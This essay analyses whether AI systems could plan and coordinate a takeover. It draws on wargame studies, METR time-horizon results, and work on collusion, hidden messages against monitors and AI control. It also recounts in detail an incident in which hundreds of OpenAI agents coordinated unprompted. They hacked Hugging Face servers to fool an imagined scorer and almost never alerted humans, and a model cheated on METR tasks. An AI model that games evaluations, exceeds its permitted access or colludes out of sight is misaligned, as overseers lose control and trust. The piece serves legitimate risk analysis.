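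The plans could also conflict with each other. Damaging one country's power grid might shut down a data centre that another plan needs. A thousand plans make 499,500 pairs. An AI could check that many, but it would need accurate facts about each plan to spot the conflicts.

The comparison with chess also makes the planner's task look too easy. A chess program has complete information about the board and the rules and can freely revise its plan between moves, whereas a planner that has hired people and rented warehouses has to pay for every change of plan.

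Another reply is that the argument assumes planning is easy for an AI. Agents built on language models may be unusually bad at it, especially when a plan runs for weeks and has to keep working after things go wrong. The first systems capable of serious harm might then plan less than a human staff would. Believers in the thousand plans can answer that they have a much stronger AI in mind, and both sides may be right about different systems. But if weak planners come first, the first takeover attempts may be clumsy and put everybody on guard.

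### Does strategy reward intelligence?

The best-known argument against a superhuman strategist is in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They accept that AI will surpass people at hacking, programming and parts of science, but doubt that extra intelligence helps much with long-range strategy.

Barak and Edelman argue that the world is hard to predict. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until a rule of thumb does about as well. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are similar, since both involve large numbers of people who are difficult to predict even individually. An AI could therefore predict further ahead than a person but still not far enough to use a plan with hundreds of branches.

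Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

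They also object to the usual picture of humans against machines, because people will have AI too. They think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use "short-term" AI, meaning systems whose work people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another that AI runs entirely. They see little reason to expect the second firm to win, and doubt that a board would blindly follow a strategy nobody could explain.

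The best reply is that a strategist doesn't need to predict the distant future. It can act, see what happens and adjust, while collecting things that are useful in almost any future, such as money and computing power. Small short-term advantages can then add up. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each small, independent contest has about an 82 percent chance of winning most of a hundred, and a 99.9 percent chance of winning most of a thousand. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it greatly weakens the argument from unpredictability. But it assumes that no single loss is fatal, which is doubtful for a planner in hiding. It also assumes that the AI has an advantage in these contests, whereas Barak and Edelman would say that humans with good short-term AI could match it.

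The planning system would not need to outperform people's short-term AI assistants if some of them were already working for it. An assistant with long-term aims might write software just as well as one without them, and its users might not notice the difference. This is a serious gap in Barak and Edelman's case. They think long-term goals are unlikely to arise from training on short tasks, but allow that this could happen by accident.

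A commenter under the essay objected, correctly, that an AI needs to find only one brilliant long-range strategy that works. But the AI would have to know beforehand which one would work.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence either way. Boards choose executives for many qualities besides quick thinking, and nobody who took the test was far beyond the best humans.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage. She points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

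Humans are the obvious counterexample, since we do dominate the other animals. Barak and Edelman attribute that mostly to language and shared knowledge, since hunter-gatherers had much the same brains as we do and far less power. But this isn't very reassuring, because AI systems can share what they know by copying files. Grace's point is a valid warning against inferring victory from intelligence alone, but it doesn't show that a clever planner would lose, especially one that already had access to what people have built.

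Grace also points out that a system can pursue a goal in familiar conditions without being good at strategy. It might tidy a house reliably but never search for a new way to do it. Such a system would be very bad at revising a plan after a surprise.

### Games against opponents

The early evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league and finished in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game. It used a language model to negotiate and a separate planning component to choose moves. But Meta had built Cicero for a single game with fixed rules.

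General-purpose models now do something similar without special training. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time.

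The models were fairly good at predicting each other's actions. Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and in games without a deadline Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude also used its reputation deliberately, usually doing what it had announced when the stakes were low and going further than it had announced once they were high.

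Deadlines changed which models won. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a limit. Its rivals had learned to expect restraint, which it abandoned when it was about to lose for good. In one game, Claude held a commanding lead with a turn to go and treated GPT-5.2's caution as weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike but still predicted that none would come.

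This failure matters for takeover because the victims would be facing a deadline. A planner might have years of records of how a government behaves in ordinary crises, but a government that expects to lose power permanently may behave quite differently, so the planner's data would be least useful when a mistake would do the most damage to its plan.

Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, so a planner that hopes to frighten people into surrender with a limited show of force could provoke them instead. A covert planner would also sometimes need to give something up and wait. No model in Payne's study ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the thirty options were concessions of some kind. The mildest choice any of them made was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9 percent of the time.

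King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the best-known figure, 95 percent, which refers to alerts and threats. Models also often used tactical nuclear weapons, in 64 to 86 percent of games depending on the model, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," though he adds that militaries already use AI to advise human strategists.

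Each pair of rivals played only six games, so the sample is small. The models are now old, and their opponents were other language models, which may be easier for a language model to predict than a cabinet of frightened politicians.

### How long a task an agent can finish

A takeover would last longer than any game of this kind. The usual measure of how long a task AI models can handle comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and reports each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

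In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how fast this number has risen. In January she guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon at the time was about five hours, and within weeks METR had estimated 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally because its uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

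An agent that completes shorter tasks only half the time would be too unreliable for a long plan. Suppose it fails at a steady rate and completes 12-hour tasks half the time. It would finish a 40-hour task about 10 percent of the time and a 160-hour task, roughly a month's work, about once in 10,000 attempts. But if it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would finish the month's work 40 percent of the time. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), named recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as one of the things AI systems still struggled with.

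Measurement has become harder since then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection took people 16 hours or more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. An agent that fakes its results would be a problem for a planning system that depended on its reports, as well as for the agent's owners.

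ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of AI time horizons hardly changes under different assumptions, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that increasing the time by the same factor isn't always equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A horizon of weeks might therefore take more progress than a count of doublings suggests.

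These results may not carry over to messy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times the length of those at Google. This suggests that a horizon of several days on software tests does not show that a system could run a campaign for several days.

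METR has been adding tasks that call for judgement. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. That judgement may be too harsh, because the same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

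In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 hard software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model solved some problems that no public model had solved. But on the open-ended task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. Choosing intermediate goals is a very similar task. METR (2026) found that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers.

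AI models have a similar weakness in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six recent models did on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

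A planning system that gave too much weight to its own first plan would revise it late, and might ignore a human helper who had correctly seen that something was wrong.

These results broadly fit Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would do best where people can grade the work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has brought its largest gains in mathematics and programming. Barak and Edelman also worried that the training signal would fade as tasks got longer, but this has been less of an obstacle than they suggested. Agents now finish far longer software tasks than they could in 2022.

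### A contest without rehearsal

A chess program learns from millions of games, and a coding agent can run its program again after an error, but the planner could not rehearse a whole takeover. It could practise parts, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, but it could not test in advance how real governments, banks and armies would react to an AI that was trying to replace them. It could simulate their reactions and replay the simulation many times, but the simulation would contain the planner's own mistakes about how they behave.

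Human conspirators have the same difficulty, and some coups succeed. But conspirators know the people they are plotting with and against, often from years of working together. They can also usually learn from earlier coups in the same country or a neighbouring one, while a misaligned AI would have no earlier AI takeover to study.

Office tests also have no opponent. Nobody at Epoch was trying to stop Fable 5.2 from writing a good report, and nobody shut the model down when it wrote a bad one. Payne's games have opponents, but they couldn't change the rules. A real government could disconnect a data centre, close the banks or ask another government for help.

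Tests may also understate what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Tests also tend to use a single model with a limited budget. A poor score is therefore better evidence about the tested system than about what a determined planner could assemble from many copies of it.

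### The Safety Report's list and what has changed

Long-term autonomous planning is probably the most important of the abilities that the Safety Report found lacking in February. The others, such as gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, are of limited value to a system that can't decide when to use them.

Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR had measured five hours at about the same time, which is consistent because METR's figure is the length of task that agents complete half the time. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, and METR has recently had trouble finding tasks that are long enough to test them.

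Access to real-world systems has changed more clearly. By December, OpenAI's newest models could break into Zero Energy, the hardened test network, without help. Two earlier models had already got into a real organisation, Hugging Face. February's judgement on access looks out of date.

AI progress may also have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate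 properly. If it is roughly right, the long-term planning that was missing in February could arrive sooner than the older trend suggests.

The evidence still points to a gap in planning. Agents can work for much longer than they could in February, but in the judgement tasks and Epoch's tests they chose poor goals and trusted bad first attempts. No public test has shown a model running a covert plan for months while people tried to find it.

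The website TakeOverBench tracks dangerous AI capabilities over time and links them to takeover scenarios. One scenario, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, describes an AI that relies on social engineering and long-horizon planning. The site says it can't predict how a takeover would unfold, but claims that scenarios like this one "become possible" once AI systems have the listed capabilities. That is a reasonable warning, but "possible" covers anything from a likely success to one chance in a million. Separate scores for persuasion and planning also can't show how well a system would use the two together while people were working against it.

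## Whether many AI agents can act as one

A planner with thousands of agents has to keep them working toward the same goal. This is hard for human conspirators because helpers desert, allies want different things, and someone reveals the plan. Whether it would be easier for AI systems depends largely on whether the agents are copies of one model or different systems from different developers.

Copies of an AI system run on the same trained network, so they have the same knowledge and habits and, by default, probably similar aims. Different systems may have different aims, in which case they would have to make a deal and rely on each other to keep it.

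### Copies and strangers

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI might behave well in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a future model, GPT-6, that could plant a weakness in code that a later model, GPT-8, could use to escape. If both models have the same goals, GPT-6 has a reason to help even without a deal. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to those of GPT-8, or of another lab's model from the same generation, than to those of any particular human. This worries him, but he acknowledges that different kinds of training could make AIs' motives differ from one another more than humans' values do.

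Two copies of an AI can still be rivals if each wants something for itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes agents that want the same prize, which only one can win, from agents that win or lose as a team. Having identical aims makes cooperation easy only in the second case.

Even selfish copies might cooperate, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. An agent facing its own copy could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the copy probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but for takeover it matters only whether AI systems would act on it.

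Agents with the same aim can also get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Both tried to let an emergency vehicle through, but one pulled over to the right and the other to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

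A short conversation would presumably have fixed this. If agents share an aim and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can adjust, since none gains by lying. Obeying a planner is therefore fairly natural for copies, whereas human subordinates usually have some interests of their own.

### Messages, promises and defectors

Besides a shared aim, agents that act together need a channel for messages and ways to divide the work, check promises and handle members that defect.

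AI agents plotting together would need a channel that overseers can't read or block, and models can hide messages inside innocent text. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model tried to do this while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, while the much older GPT-2 never managed it. The rate rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked, as copies of one model often would. These models are very weak by the standards of December 2026, but a success rate of one in four would be far too low to rely on for a plot, because the watcher would catch most of the messages.

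Programs can sometimes cooperate without exchanging messages. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and where only two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut each other. However, each program only had to set one price, and its rival's price was posted on a sign. A takeover would involve thousands of different tasks, so the agents would almost certainly have to communicate.

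When AI agents divide up a job, as when people do, it can be hard to tell whose actions made it succeed or fail. If the planner credits the wrong agent, it will assign the next important job badly as well.

Checking promises is harder. A promise is credible when others believe its maker will keep it, usually because the maker can't break it or would suffer for doing so. People rely on contracts and courts, which are no use to conspirators. Programs could in theory read each other's code, or run copies of each other to see what they would do. Hammond and colleagues report that this mutual transparency has no practical applications yet. They also warn that an agent able to commit itself to a promise can also commit itself to a threat, so better commitments among AI systems could lead to extortion as well as cooperation.

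Conspiracies have traditionally been vulnerable to defectors. If 20 agents join a plot and each independently has a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that none of them does is about 12 percent. If the agents are copies that always make the same choice, that chance rises to 90 percent, because they are in effect making one decision. A plot among copies would therefore tend either to have every copy's support or to fail immediately.

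### Bargains between different systems

Different systems would need a reason to trust each other. Suppose two systems with unrelated aims have a 40 percent chance of taking over together and agree to split control evenly. If both would keep the agreement, each has an expected share of 20 percent of control over the world. Suppose each also values continuing to work for humans as much as 5 percent of control. Joining is then worthwhile only for a system that estimates a more than 25 percent chance that its partner will keep the agreement.

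In general, joining a plot is worthwhile for an AI when *p* × *s* × *t* is greater than *a*, where *p* is the chance that the plot succeeds, *s* is the promised share, *t* is the chance that the partner honours the deal and *a* is the value of the alternative. People can raise *a* by offering a reward for exposing plots. If an AI valued that reward as much as 10 percent of control, and believed that people would deliver it, the trust it needed in its partner would rise to 50 percent.

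Some sceptics think such alliances would be weak because AI systems with unlimited ambitions would be rivals. If each wants to remake the world in its own way, an alliance would last only until one partner could overpower the other, and either might do better by siding with humans. The usual reply is that both systems would prefer an even chance of controlling the world to being switched off by people. That seems a good reason to form an alliance, but a system that expects its ally to betray it after they win has less to gain from winning, and so less reason to join.

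Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently advanced AI could solve the trust problem. In an example Carlsmith discusses, an AI that wants paperclips inspects the code of an AI that wants staples and finds a binding commitment to share the proceeds of a takeover. Carlsmith points out that with today's kind of neural network, the staple AI would need to be able to modify its own network in the right way. The paperclip AI would need good enough methods for reading such networks to verify the promise, and the two would probably have to keep those methods from humans.

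Making a deal is even harder when one partner doesn't exist yet. By the time GPT-8 could use the weakness that GPT-6 had planted, it would have no practical need to repay the favour. Yudkowsky suggests that GPT-6 might predict whether GPT-8 would repay it and help only if it would, and that GPT-8 would repay because it understood this. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle whether such deals could work, but he thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that they could and that the AI systems would unite against people, who start with most of the power. Yudkowsky has vastly superhuman AI in mind, and Carlsmith is not sure that the argument applies to AI that is only somewhat better than humans.

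### Drexler's separate services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects the picture of AI as a population of minds that might unite. He argues that people can get most of what they want from very capable AI by building many separate services. One might design a part, another look for faults in the design, and a third estimate the cost. Each would have a bounded task with limited time and computing, and none would need plans that extended beyond its task.

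Drexler argues that developers can design against collusion. They can train systems on different data, give them different information and opposing roles, and prevent them from remembering earlier jobs. A false answer would then have to fool critics with no common history and no reason to protect it, and one honest critic could expose it. Independent systems are also much more likely than copies to include one that reports collusion, which supports Drexler's view.

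Hammond and colleagues note that many proposals for making AI safe use one AI system to check or attack another, and that these proposals could fail if the two systems secretly cooperated. Some researchers have dismissed otherwise promising ways of controlling AI because they fear this.

The standard reply to Drexler is that if twenty systems are much smarter than us and would all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to think we can stop them from cooperating. They would notice that people had set them against each other and look for a way around it. Drexler answers that this assumes the systems are agents with lasting aims that cooperation would serve, and he proposes not to build such agents. A system can, for example, design an excellent bridge without caring what happens to the world afterwards.

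That answer is sound, but it leaves two problems. One is that services can together be more like an agent than any of them is alone. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a termite colony, which builds mounds very well even though no single termite could build one or plausibly has the goal of building one. They acknowledge that such claims about advanced AI are quite speculative.

The more serious problem is that customers pay for agents that take on a whole project, so a careful developer that sells only bounded services may lose to one that sells agents. Drexler hopes that people could use bounded systems to strengthen the world's defences before more dangerous ones arrive. Developers could follow his design, but by 2026 the leading companies were training agents to work for days and to cooperate with each other.

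### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on how AI agents organise themselves comes from an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

Agents had already begun leaving each other notes in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training needed a file it didn't have and left a message on a shared internal service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and started to add their own. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the notes. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.

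*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the following days. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

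No person told the agents to organise. The main thing they had in common was being given an impossible task. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they set out to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

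The agents were trying to pass an evaluation, and nothing in either report suggests that they wanted power over people, but they gained access along the way. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. This illustrates, on a small scale, the usual argument that an AI might seek power because it helps with other goals.

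The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up a check of that kind, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on a check that did not exist. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, and sharing information can spread it further. A planning system made of copies would have this weakness too, and might badly need an agent that reasons differently.

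### Who led

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 founded the main board by asking for ideas about its impossible task. About ten hours later, an agent that the investigators call PHASEONE[big] arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] took over much of the research. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything."

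PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments. It assigned some agents to build easier versions of the test programs, some to study the scorer, and some to find ways of falsifying the record of their work. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

It was still one of many rival coordinators, not a commander. By one estimate, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from about 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent on 11 July. It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founder had first suggested looking there, and another agent found a way in. Most of the rest joined after seeing that the attack worked, and agents named JAN183411 and LILY took on the job of dividing up the attackers. Only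 25 of the 100 agents in the motive study showed signs of joining because of an assignment or a division of labour.

Several agents led parts of the work, but none led all of it. Their organization looks more like a large volunteer software project than an army. Agents picked a "lane" to work in, often without much thought about whether it would help their own task. They named an owner for each piece of shared work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering.

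These rules worked surprisingly well at times. When the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared, a teammate hesitated to replace it without permission. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown to allow for vetoes, and then went ahead. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and wrote that it would hold off on making changes and keep watch. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. A colleague vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent obeyed, although both were using a computer that other agents had hacked.

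At other times the rules failed. One agent invited objections to a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could confirm who had sent them. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had posted keys, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

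### Loyalty and its limits

The agents' willingness to take losses for each other is probably the most alarming part of the story. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them, so PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent, telling it that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others and asking it to honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the agent weighed the budget it would lose against fairness to the group, and it decided to go ahead.

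However, many volunteers thought that they had already lost, because they had seen a flag in a way that they expected the scorer to penalize. They called themselves "poisoned". An agent that expects to fail a task anyway loses little by giving it up, so the incident is much weaker evidence about what agents would do for each other if they had something to lose.

Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any defection, and no agents that benefited from others' work without contributing. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, but most objections had little effect. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

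If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the others, the chance of no reports would have been about 1 in 170,000. The agents were clearly not independent. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two models worked together without difficulty, which is some evidence that AI agents can cooperate even when they aren't copies of the same model. But both came from the same company and had the same goal in the test, so they had no conflicting aims to bargain over. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about whether, for example, a Chinese model and an American one could agree to share control of the world.

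The result is also mixed for Drexler's idea. The agents had separate tasks with limited budgets, somewhat like his services, and they cooperated anyway. But they were nearly identical, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company thinks the habit of improvising channels came from training with an official collaboration tool, and that further training then rewarded it. A fair test of Drexler's idea would use systems with different training and opposing roles.

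The organisation was also fragile. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven agents they had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then, and activity on the board fell sharply. PHASEONE10841 had prepared a successor for its research, but nobody had done the same for the attack. To survive for months, a planner would need to prepare for such losses, as human armies routinely do.

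One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". I agree that it was a major warning about how quickly agents can organise, since it grew from one request for help to more than 50 participants within hours, with no plan beforehand. It is more limited as evidence about takeover, because a takeover would depend on hiding from humans and the agents rarely showed any interest in that.

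### Whether trust between AIs would also help people

Some critics of the collusion argument think that whatever lets AI systems trust each other would also help people check them. If AI systems can plot by email, a person can read the emails, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. If one model can inspect another's network to see whether it will keep a promise, the inspected model's owner can use the same method to see whether it is loyal. That owner can also examine the model as often as it likes, while a rival company's model normally can't examine it at all.

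This is a strong argument against stories in which AI systems can read each other's intentions perfectly while people can't read them at all. It suggests that trust among AI systems and human control over them will tend to improve together. But it applies mainly to different systems. Copies with the same aims need much less proof of each other's intentions, so they could cooperate before anyone had good ways to inspect AI systems.

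The Hugging Face incident partly supports the argument. The agents' board was as open to people as to newcomers, and outsiders later used it to reconstruct who had asked whom to do what, but nobody made full use of it in time. Even though people could see the messages, the agents could understand them more easily. They often understood notes that seemed to Wijk and colleagues to contain too little context, possibly because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

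There was also too much for people to read, so the investigators had to give most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no lies but say they could not rule out a misleading analysis. They also think the model's summaries may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. If people need AI to monitor AI, the independence of the monitoring systems matters as much as the quality of the inspection tools, and Drexler's advice to use varied systems looks sensible.

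### Authorised teams

AI agents also work in teams that people have set up. OpenAI's collaboration tool lets a model start a few helpers, give each part of a task and exchange information with them. The agents on the message board did much the same without permission, and on a far larger scale.

Computer-checked mathematical proofs suit teams of agents unusually well because a program accepts or rejects each step. An agent doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote a step, since careless or dishonest work will normally fail the check. The agents on the message board could check a few of their answers in a similar way. For example, one of them confirmed the method for producing flags by comparing its result with a real flag. But they had no quick way to test their predictions of when their computers would restart, and they confidently spread wrong theories until events disproved them.

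Most of the work in a takeover would be more like predicting the restarts than writing a proof. No program can verify that a minister will stay bribed or that a general believes a threat, so the planner would have to rely on its agents' reports, and agents can be wrong about such things without detecting the error.

Getting many agents to act as one is hard even with permission, as Wijk and colleagues' own investigation shows. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing on agents that often managed large trees of helpers, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch some of these errors for some time, although they could question the agents openly and rerun the work. A planner in hiding would have fewer chances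 to question its agents or rerun their work.

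## Computers, money and machines

Agents that cooperate perfectly still need computers to run on, money to pay for them, and people or machines to do physical work. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument about numbers of copies starts with the computers. He assumes only that an AI can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer, not that it is superintelligent, and argues that enough of these workers with a shared aim would threaten civilization even if none of them was brilliant.

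### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the computers can still be used when the training ends. A developer with enough computers to train a human-level AI could therefore run a huge number of copies of it.

Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI appears around 2036 and takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train. He also assumes that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a figure based on comparing computers with the human brain. The same amount of computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces.

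One reader asked what would happen if the developer spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky answered that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. He also expects the population of AI copies to grow from there, because they could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run AI.

The estimate depends on the two big numbers and on the assumptions that the copies match people across nearly all remote work, cooperate against humans, and keep their computers after people realize what the copies are doing.

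### The same estimate with 2026 models

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. But an AI also needs much less computing to do a day's work than he assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model produces about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's day of work.

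By these figures, the computing that trained Grok 4 could do between 5 million and 27 million years of work, counting a year as 365 eight-hour days. This is between a tenth and a sixtieth of Karnofsky's number. The true range is wider, since Chan and colleagues think a day's work could take ten times more or fewer tokens. The calculation also combines one company's training run with another's running costs. Still, Epoch AI finds that the computing used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would come around 2030, several years before Karnofsky's date.

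Other estimates start from the chips that developers already use to serve customers. Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's potential workforce at about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The ranges are wide largely because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a day of human work. When Epoch AI instead divided OpenAI's computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain, it got only about 100,000 workers.

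These numbers could also rise quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI at a fixed level of ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing available to run it grows 2.5 times. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year, so 7 million workers would become 175 million after one year and more than 4 billion after two. That would require developers to put all their progress into running more copies without improving the models. In practice, they use much of it to build more capable models, which may be the greater danger.

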